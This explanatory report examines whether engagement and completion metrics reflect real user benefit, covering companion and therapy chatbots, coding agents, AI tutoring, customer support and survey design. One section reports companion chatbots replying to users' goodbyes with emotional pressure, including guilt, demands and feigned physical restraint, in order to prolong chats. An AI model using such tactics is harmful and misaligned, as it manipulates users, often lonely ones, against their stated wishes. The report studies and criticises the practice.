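Another survey that followed people over time found some evidence of a vicious circle in which lonely people turned to chatbots for companionship and then became lonelier. However, PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that more chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later. A drop would be expected if chatbots were replacing friends. The researchers called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

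### Experiments in which companions reduced loneliness

Randomised experiments are more favourable to AI companions than these surveys, at least in the short term. Every participant in *Neural steering vectors* talked to some kind of chatbot, whereas *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) also compares companions with other ways to spend the time. In one of its experiments, people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the companion or a person. It didn't clearly change after watching YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among people who did nothing.

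Many participants failed a confusing comprehension question, so the researchers excluded about half of them from the main analysis, but including them gave similar results. In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a caring companion, compared with 2.1 points after the same time with an efficient but unemotional assistant. It did not fall with a chatbot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. The companion's advantage came largely from making people feel heard.

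In a third experiment, which lasted a week, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day were less lonely after each chat than before it, by an average of 6 points. They were also less lonely after their chats than a control group that only answered a daily question about loneliness. The gap between the groups did not grow over the week, so the experiment shows that people could get relief each day, but not that the relief accumulated. In this case, returning daily was a reasonable sign of a daily benefit.

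People who sent more messages also had slightly larger drops in loneliness, about 0.8 points more for every ten extra messages. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that more use of a companion goes with more benefit. However, the result was barely statistically significant, and people chose how much to write, so a good conversation may have both cheered them up and led them to write more.

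*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, it found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. It might also have missed a few hours of relief after each chat, because its questionnaires asked about feelings and relationships in general.

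Rare but very large benefits might not show up in such a small trial either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that calls the relief from loneliness temporary, also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. Nobody can know what these users would have done without it. But if even a few were right, that benefit would matter far more than a small change in average mood.

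### Therapy chatbots

The evidence of benefit is stronger for therapy chatbots than for companion chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. Depression consistently fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomised trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks had less depression than students who only received information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 67th.

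This means that some chatbots can help people, but not that the most engaging ones help most. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, came close to testing whether they do. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to either Limbic Care, a therapy app with a chatbot, or a digital workbook. Both taught the same CBT course for six weeks. The main difference was that the app taught through conversation and also offered emotional support.

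People with the app opened it 2.4 times as often as others opened the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, but their anxiety and depression did not improve more. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that makes the app, had predicted that it would reduce symptoms more, so they had no commercial reason to find this result.

The trial avoids the main problem with comparing heavy and light users because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two products, one of which caused the extra use. On average, the extra time brought no more relief. A company that chose between the products by return visits or minutes of use would have recorded a large success with no matching gain in health.

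Engagement still matters in therapy, because a workbook can't help people who don't open it. The trial's participants were paid and answered weekly surveys, so they may have been more diligent with the workbook than most people would be. In ordinary life, an engaging app might reach people who would soon give up on a workbook. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either group would have improved without treatment.

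How people used the app may have mattered more than how long they used it. Limbic Care offers "guided sessions", in which the chatbot helps a person explore a problem and then recommends an exercise. Anxiety fell more and wellbeing improved more among people who chose these sessions. McFadyen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because people who choose structured sessions may already be more motivated to change.

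This problem is the reverse of the one in the ChatGPT trial. There, heavy use can look harmful because people may turn to a general chatbot for company during a bad month. With a therapy app such as Ash, people may use it more because they are recovering, which makes heavy use look helpful.

### Conversations that people were trying to leave

Some of the extra time people spend with a chatbot comes after they have already decided to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In records from three chatbots, they found that between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

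They then had an AI model play the user in 200 brief chats on each of six popular apps, announcing at the end of each chat that it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to prolong the chat, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did so.

De Freitas and colleagues see a commercial motive, since most of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases. However, the audit recorded only what the apps wrote. The companies may not have planned these replies, because a chatbot can also learn them in training.

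To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
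|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that every manipulative reply increased engagement, by as much as 14 times, though from a baseline of only about one message for every four people. The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made some people angry enough to argue. Others stayed to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to go.

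Some of the replies would probably drive users away. When the chatbot pretended to grab someone's arm, messages increased about sevenfold, but people also became much more likely to say they would leave the app. If they meant it, a company that tracked return visits for long enough would see users leaving, even though a test that counted messages would favour the reply.

Return visits would be much less useful for detecting the hint. It prolonged conversations more than any other reply, but made people no more likely than a neutral goodbye did to say they would stop using the app, criticise it to others or want to sue its maker. They recognised it as more manipulative, but apparently didn't mind enough to act on it. The hint resembles the teasers that OpenAI set out to reduce in ChatGPT.

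The hint might become less effective with repetition, as the warm chatbots lost some of their appeal over 20 sessions. De Freitas and colleagues used it only once on each person, in a conversation the person was paid to start. A regular user who has learned that the "one more thing" is never worth hearing may close the app.

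## Does finishing a task, lesson or video mean the user benefited?

Companies count several very different events as completion, and these events benefit users differently. Completion rate still looks more trustworthy than time spent, because finishing something usually gives a person a reason to stop. A company that counted finished tasks would gain nothing from a chatbot that hints at "one more thing" when the user says goodbye.

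| What the company counts | What would count as benefit |
|---|---|
| A video played to the end | The viewer enjoyed it or learned from it, and would choose it again on reflection |
| An accepted code suggestion | The programmer has working code sooner and doesn't have to repair it later |
| An AI agent's finished task | The people responsible for the project accept the work and keep it |
| A finished lesson or exercise | The student can solve similar problems later without help |
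| A closed support chat | The customer's problem is solved and they don't have to ask again |

### Videos of different lengths

Completion rate favours short videos and watch time favours long ones, even when viewers like both equally. Suppose someone watches all of a 10-second clip and three minutes of a 10-minute documentary. The clip has the higher completion rate, 100% to 30%, but the documentary has 18 times the watch time. Neither figure shows which one the viewer preferred. These biases are why some video makers shortened their videos and others lengthened them after YouTube moved to watch time.

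Ranking models can make the bias worse. *DVR* (2022), a study of short-video apps, tested several leading models that predict watch time. The models overestimated watch time for long videos and underestimated it for short ones, so they recommended almost no short videos.

*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, 2022) describes a correction for video length that the Chinese video app Kuaishou has used. It compares each viewing with viewings of videos of similar length. Someone who watches three minutes of a 10-minute video might have watched longer than 80% of viewers, while finishing a 10-second clip might be ordinary. The model predicts this ranking and then converts it into seconds.

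Completion also doesn't measure how interested a viewer was. Of two people who finish a 10-second clip, one might have watched for another five minutes if it had continued, while the other was about to leave, but both have a watch time of 10 seconds and a completion rate of 100%. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) therefore estimates how long each person would have watched if the video had not ended.

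Both corrections improve the estimate of a viewer's interest, but they don't make it a better measure of benefit. Zhan's evidence of success was that people on Kuaishou watched more, which would also happen if the system had become better at finding clips that make people want to keep watching.

### Accepted code and the feeling of productivity

In the early days of Copilot, which suggests code as people type, GitHub's researchers tested whether accepting suggestions was a sign that the tool was useful. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched about 2,000 users' survey answers to their usage records. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Of the measures tested, acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive users felt, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between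 users in how productive they felt.

The researchers also recorded whether accepted code remained unchanged up to ten minutes later. This predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did, although it should be closer to real usefulness, since a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time. Programmers may get their sense of productivity largely from accepting suggestions, or editing a suggestion may be a normal part of using it. Acceptance rates are still used, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed measure of productivity for such tools.

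Ziegler and colleagues measured how productive people felt, which can differ from how productive they were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found such a difference in a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. A company that asked these developers whether its tool helped would have recorded a clear benefit.

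### Are programmers still slower with AI?

The slowdown applied to the tools of early 2025 and no longer describes programming with AI well. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, using data collected from August 2025 onward. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part and 30% to 50% held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

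Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer leaves half of the high-savings tasks out of the experiment, the measured average falls to about 27%. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' expectations were therefore somewhat informative, even though their estimates in the first trial were far too optimistic.

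METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The program's running time is an objective measure, but the pilot was small, covered only one task, and compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

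METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gives evidence of large gains, based on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where completion is easiest to check.

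Working faster with AI doesn't always mean producing more of value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an attractive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project barely needs one. A count of finished tasks gives that dashboard the same weight as a research finding. The survey figures are also self-reported. METR could check public work from only two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and it concluded that both had overstated them.

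### When almost every task is finished

If users already finish nearly everything, completion rate can't show much improvement. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied what happened when a US export directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

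The measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged, or added to the project, within a week. The merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, which could easily be chance. But these developers had already merged about 93% of their pull requests before its release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own changes in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so for most of these projects a merge meant only that the developer considered the work done.

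Hua also counted the pull requests merged each week, a measure with no such ceiling. After six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who did not, with a margin of error from −4.9% to +10.2%. This rules out a very large rise in finished work, at least in the first week. Hua suspects that older models could already handle the tasks developers usually gave them.

This is compatible with METR's pilot, which found a large advantage for Fable 5 over an even older model. METR measured how good the result was after a given amount of work, while Hua measured whether people finished. A better model could save a developer an hour or produce a faster program without changing the number of merges.

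### Passing tests and passing review

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Developers often use automated tests to decide whether an agent has finished a coding task. To see whether these tests were enough, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

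METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for disagreement between reviewers. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as 100% and a 34% rate as 50%. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem.

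Some changes that pass the tests are wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing changes from three AI systems were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of all changes from an older system were wrong but passed. These figures are well below half, which suggests that many of the changes METR's maintainers rejected worked but fell short in other ways. *SWE-Gate* (2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction. Each problem includes an example repair that passes the functional test but breaks a requirement a reviewer might set.

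METR's result doesn't mean that AI agents can't satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current ones may do better.

Studies of agents in everyday use are more favourable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and comparable human developers through review and for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Developers reversed changes by the agent Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by the agent Devin 1.3 times as often. The agents may have had easier tasks, but the results suggest that agents' work usually lasts once a project accepts it.

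Even good code takes time to review, and agents produce a lot of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 companies. AI tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. When one developer's agent finishes a task, a colleague still has to review the code, and a count of finished tasks leaves out the colleague's time.

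At one organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), AI-written code was on course to grow 45-fold, from about four million lines a year to 15 million a month. A practitioner there had no way to work out what the extra code was worth, and thought its volume should be a warning signal rather than a target for staff.

### Better practice, worse exams

For a student, a finished exercise is useful mainly for what it teaches. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a test of two chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. During maths practice, some pupils had a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, some had a version instructed to protect learning, and the rest had only their notes and textbook. All then took an exam without help.

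| | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | No clear difference |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often asked for the answer and copied it. Pupils with the tutor version, which the researchers designed with teachers' input, more often asked for help or tried the problem themselves. The tutor version largely removed the harm but didn't improve exam results. A company that looked only at practice grades would have believed that both versions helped pupils and that the tutor more than doubled their performance.

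Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so the pupils couldn't have corrected this impression. Approval ratings would probably not have revealed the harm either, just as they don't reveal false beliefs that a user still holds.

A similar pattern appears outside experiments. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

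The researchers then looked at test questions that check whether students remember earlier material. Compared with graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. If students had previously answered 70% of word problems correctly, these changes would take them to about 64% with supervision and 81% without it.

The researchers couldn't see who used AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The size of the fall on supervised tests is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, but their results cast doubt on the platform's records of what students have mastered. Causes other than AI use, such as a change in the curriculum, would not easily explain the opposite results on the two kinds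 of test.

Newer experiments have had similar results. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three by Liu and others (2026), in which AI help improved people's maths and reading but made them less persistent and less successful once they had to work alone. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished the task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about their own code. They preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less.

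Among students with the agent, those who automatically accepted its edits tended to understand their code less well. The comparison was not randomised, so weaker students may have accepted more edits. Still, it shows that a high acceptance rate can mean that users have stopped checking the edits. Someone who only wants a working web page has still benefited, but a student who is taking a course to learn programming may not have.

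AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, in a study of 274 people, scores rose by 17% among those who received hints written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among those who had no help. The hints came from a fixed set, so people couldn't ask a chatbot for anything else. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that AI mentoring can help students manage their own learning if it isn't allowed to supply answers. AI help probably reduces learning when it lets students finish an exercise without doing the thinking.

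### Closed support chats

Customer service departments often count the chats they close, or the share that a chatbot handles without a human. Closing a chat or having a chatbot handle it saves the company money whether or not the customer's problem is solved. In July 2026, Meta introduced metrics for its business chatbots, including the total number of conversations handled. Meta said the metrics will help businesses "boost customer engagement and sales" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds new metrics to track business chatbot performance*).

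Repeat contacts are a better test. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 human support agents an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Two of the six researchers worked for Alibaba, but the study reports failures as well as successes. Agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and the share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days did not change.

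Customers made contact again after 38% of all chats, so by Alibaba's own measure, those chats had not solved the problem. Only about 15% of chats received a customer rating. The higher ratings may reflect a real benefit, because a quick and attentive reply is worth something even if the refund takes just as long, but they don't show that the assistant solved more problems.

The average also hid a decline among the best agents. When those with the highest earlier ratings got the assistant, they worked faster, but their ratings fell and more of their customers got in touch again, which a manager looking only at speed would have missed. Ni and colleagues suggest the tool disrupted how they worked, since they spent longer away from each conversation while handling several at once.

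Ni and colleagues contrast their results with those of Brynjolfsson and others (2025), who studied technical support for businesses. In that study, an AI assistant increased the number of problems solved per hour, with little average change in satisfaction or in the share of problems solved. The rise in completions was a real gain in productivity because the quality of service stayed about the same.

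Repeat contacts can also be misleading, because customers who give up don't come back. A company could reduce repeat contacts by making its support so frustrating that people stop trying. It helps to have someone read the conversations. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an AI system that answers customers directly. Experts who reviewed 747 conversations found at least one error in 9.3% of those with the new system, compared with 25.9% in the control group. After release, the system handled between 84% and 88% of requests automatically, but that figure alone couldn't show that its advice had improved. The evidence comes from the system's developers, so an outside review would be more convincing.

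### When completion is good evidence

Completion is a good proxy for benefit when someone with no stake in the completion count checks the outcome outside the product soon afterwards. An unaided exam at the end of a practice session with a chatbot comes close, because the chatbot can't supply the answers, little else has happened in the meantime, and the grade doesn't depend on how many exercises the pupil finished.

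Each condition matters separately. A developer who merges their own pull request makes a quick decision outside the AI tool, but they are judging their own work. A maintainer from another project has less reason to be generous. An independent check a year later may be accurate, but by then the company will have released many new versions, and the user's life will have changed for other reasons.

Goodhart's law applies to good checks too. Automated tests, for example, become weaker evidence of good code if a company trains its agent to pass them.

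## What can be measured instead, and does it work?

Some measures are closer to user benefit than clicks, thumbs-ups or finished tasks. Companies can survey users about individual posts, score content for quality, count complaints, follow users for months, and review or test a new version before release. Several of these measures have improved real products, but people or models can game all of them. The measures closest to user benefit are also slow and often need far more participants than an ordinary launch test.

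### Surveys about single posts

An item survey asks a user about one post or video, for example whether it was worth their time. Only a small fraction of users see such a question, so the company trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings, and adds the predictions to its ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used such surveys. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, calls the practice "far from pervasive" across the industry.

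The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help a company that chooses from thousands of posts. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer will average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean when users rate them, a fifth of the 2.67 that perfect predictions would give.

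The largest published test comes from Facebook's short-video feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users rate how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules predicted a match from users' behaviour, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on survey answers. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

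This is good evidence that users can report something about their interests that engagement signals miss. It is weaker evidence of benefit, because a person trying to give up gambling may still rate betting videos as a close match to their interests. Meta also trained and judged the model with the same kind of survey, so higher ratings were likely if the training worked at all.

Survey results depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants said people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once used a scale on which four of the five options were positive. A company can also choose wording for convenience. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The question then gave the company an uncontroversial reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote.

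A company can even choose a survey question because it predicts return visits. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They then compared how well this question and two others predicted who would return the next day.

| Survey answer added to the model | Next-day returns predicted correctly |
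|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Likely to come back for more posts like this | 83.0% |
| Video was worth your time | 78.0% |
| Video matches your interests | 78.2% |

Knowing whether a video was worth someone's time did not help predict whether they would return. One video is a small part of a day's use, so this result doesn't prove that return visits are unrelated to value. But a company that picks its survey by how well it predicts retention will discard the question that comes closest to measuring benefit. Users still gained something from the question Meta preferred. When Bakhshi and colleagues added its predicted answers to the ranking for two weeks, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

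Some researchers do not separate satisfaction from engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training a video app's ranking on questionnaires improved users' answers, but it also treats longer watch time as a sign of "sustained user value". *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) measures user satisfaction in its live test by return visits, time spent, views, likes and similar actions. A company that defines satisfaction this way can't tell when people are using its product more but enjoying it less.

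### Quality scores, complaints and controls

A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it, for example by how informative it is or whether it is spam. The scores can come from paid raters, a model trained on their judgements, or a simple rule. The best evidence for such scores comes from long experiments at YouTube and Facebook, in which demoting clickbait eventually increased use. Their weakness is that the company decides what counts as good, and publishers can learn to imitate whatever scores well.

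Some platforms instead look at who engages with a post, and favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that drew a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side. Twitter used the same idea to choose which corrections to show beneath misleading tweets, and found that people rated the chosen corrections as more helpful. This approach might also offset the bias towards users' own political side that Milli and colleagues found when they ranked tweets by stated preference. A group trying to game it would need convincing accounts on both sides, which is harder than buying likes. But the approach also disadvantages accurate posts that one side doesn't want to hear.

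Complaints are informative but rare. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when it ranked posts partly by the predicted chance that a user would dismiss them, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. The main risk is that people complain strategically. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported tweets to help their own account or cause. Some platforms therefore limit how much reports can count, or consider giving each user a trust score.

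Settings that let users change their own feed mean platforms don't have to guess what they want, but on most platforms only a few percent of users change them. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making the controls more prominent. Even when few people use these settings, their choices can be very informative. When Meta let people ask for more or less of a kind of post, some liked a post and then asked to see less of the same kind.

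Language models may make controls easier to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a system that accepts requests such as "movies with inclement weather". A language model first judges how well many films fit many sample requests, and a faster model learns to copy its judgements. The system then combines two scores for each film:

score = usual engagement score + w × predicted fit with the request

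Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried the system for eight minutes and ordinary filters alone for another eight. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations 5.7 out of 7 with the system and 4.9 with filters alone. They had already seen 5% of the films recommended with the system, compared with 15% with filters alone. They marked a similar share of films as interesting in both cases, but 19 film enthusiasts are too few to show that engagement would not fall on a large platform. A company could also game the control by offering a text box, setting the weight w close to zero and saying that users are in charge of their feeds.

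### How many people a launch test needs

A company could include a wellbeing questionnaire in every A/B test, but most tests would then be much too small. By the usual conventions, a test should have a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 2 from the fact that both groups' averages are uncertain. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. An effect of 0.05 SD takes 6,272 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 SD takes 156,800.

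If only 5% of users answer the questionnaire, a test for an effect of 0.01 SD needs more than 3 million users in each group.

Rare harms are harder still to detect in an average. Suppose a new version of a chatbot makes 1% of users worse off by 0.5 SD, a large effect, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.005 SD, so the company needs 627,200 answers per group to have a good chance of noticing. It needs far fewer if it knows which users are likely to be harmed and measures them separately.

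| Whom the company surveys | Average effect among them | Answers needed per group | Users per group needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.005 SD | 627,200 | 627,200 |
| A tenth of users that includes everyone harmed | 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 62,720 |
| Only the 1% who are harmed | 0.5 SD | 63 | About 6,300 |

Knowing even roughly who is at risk cuts the number of answers needed a hundredfold. At-risk groups may be smaller than 1% of users, like the 0.15% of ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If a new version harmed only those users, by 0.5 SD, a test comparing averages across all users would need about 28 million people in each test group. A test of only the affected users would need 63 in each, and the company could find that many among about 42,000 users.

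A larger test of the average wouldn't solve the problem, because the average can be misleading. If the other 99% of users in the example each gained 0.01 SD, the overall effect would be +0.0049 SD. With enough users, the test would correctly detect a small average improvement, and the company would release a version that seriously harms one user in a hundred.

A company that monitors subgroups should choose them using information from before the test, such as earlier patterns of use. If it selects people who became attached to the chatbot during the test, the new version may have changed who is in the group, so the two sides of the test would no longer be comparable. Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, at least one is likely. Dividing the 5% risk among the 20 groups raises the number of answers needed from 63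 to about 120, which is still small.

Workshop participants disagreed about how often such differences occur. Several platforms frequently saw large differences between countries, ages or levels of use, while others thought they were rare. YouTube researchers have described a change to its recommendations aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content, rather than at the average user. A company that wanted reassuring results could still choose groups in which it expected to find nothing. Studying groups separately can also intrude on privacy, since a company has to work out who is lonely or unwell before it can check how they are doing.

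### Waiting for the outcome

Long holdouts can detect slow effects, but the team still has to choose what to measure. If it counts only daily users in a year-long holdout, a habit-forming feature will look like a success. Adding a wellbeing questionnaire would help if the groups were large enough.

Holdouts also combine the effects of many changes. If a team releases one change that improves wellbeing by 0.03 SD and another that reduces it by 0.02 SD, the holdout will show a gain of about 0.01 SD, and the team may never learn that the second change did harm. Withholding safety fixes from the old version would expose people to known risks, but including them means that the holdout can't measure their effect.

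A more direct method is to ask people days or weeks later how things turned out. *Position*, a machine learning conference paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), proposes optional follow-ups about outcomes such as regret and progress towards a goal. A follow-up could catch problems that an immediate rating misses, such as a student copying homework and then failing the exam. The paper suggests using the answers first to evaluate chatbots, and to train them only after there is evidence that the answers are valid.

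The main weakness of follow-up surveys is that unhappy users may not reply. In a made-up example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice, and a month later 800 are glad they followed it and 200 regret it. Half of the satisfied users answer the survey, but only a fifth of the dissatisfied users do, because most of them have deleted the app. The company receives 400 positive answers and 40 negative ones, and concludes that 91% of users were satisfied when the true figure is 80%. If a new version of the chatbot drove away the remaining dissatisfied users, measured satisfaction would rise to 100%.

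A company can reduce this bias by emailing a random sample of past users, including people who have left, and reporting how many didn't reply. It should also ask factual questions, such as whether they have slept, gone to work or spoken to their family. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a false belief may still be grateful a month later, but can answer these questions.

### Expert review

People can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure. After its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let concerns about such problems block a launch.

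Experts can also help define what a good answer is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that produced 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. But advising on standards does not give experts the power to stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that could block the model even from internal use, but these check for misbehavior, not whether the model is good for its users.

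A company could weaken expert review by choosing agreeable experts, giving them only two days, or asking for their opinion after it has announced the release date. Outsiders could judge a review process more easily if companies published how often reviewers objected and how often managers overruled them.

### Automated tests for chatbots

In an automated test, a chatbot responds to a set of difficult conversations, and another AI model grades its answers. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who may have psychosis or mania. It has since made both part of its standard review before release, according to its report on the GPT-5.1 models. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* focuses on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy. To test for manipulative design, a developer could repeat De Freitas and colleagues'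 audit of how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye.

Both companies publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures for the 2025 update come from a news story, *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

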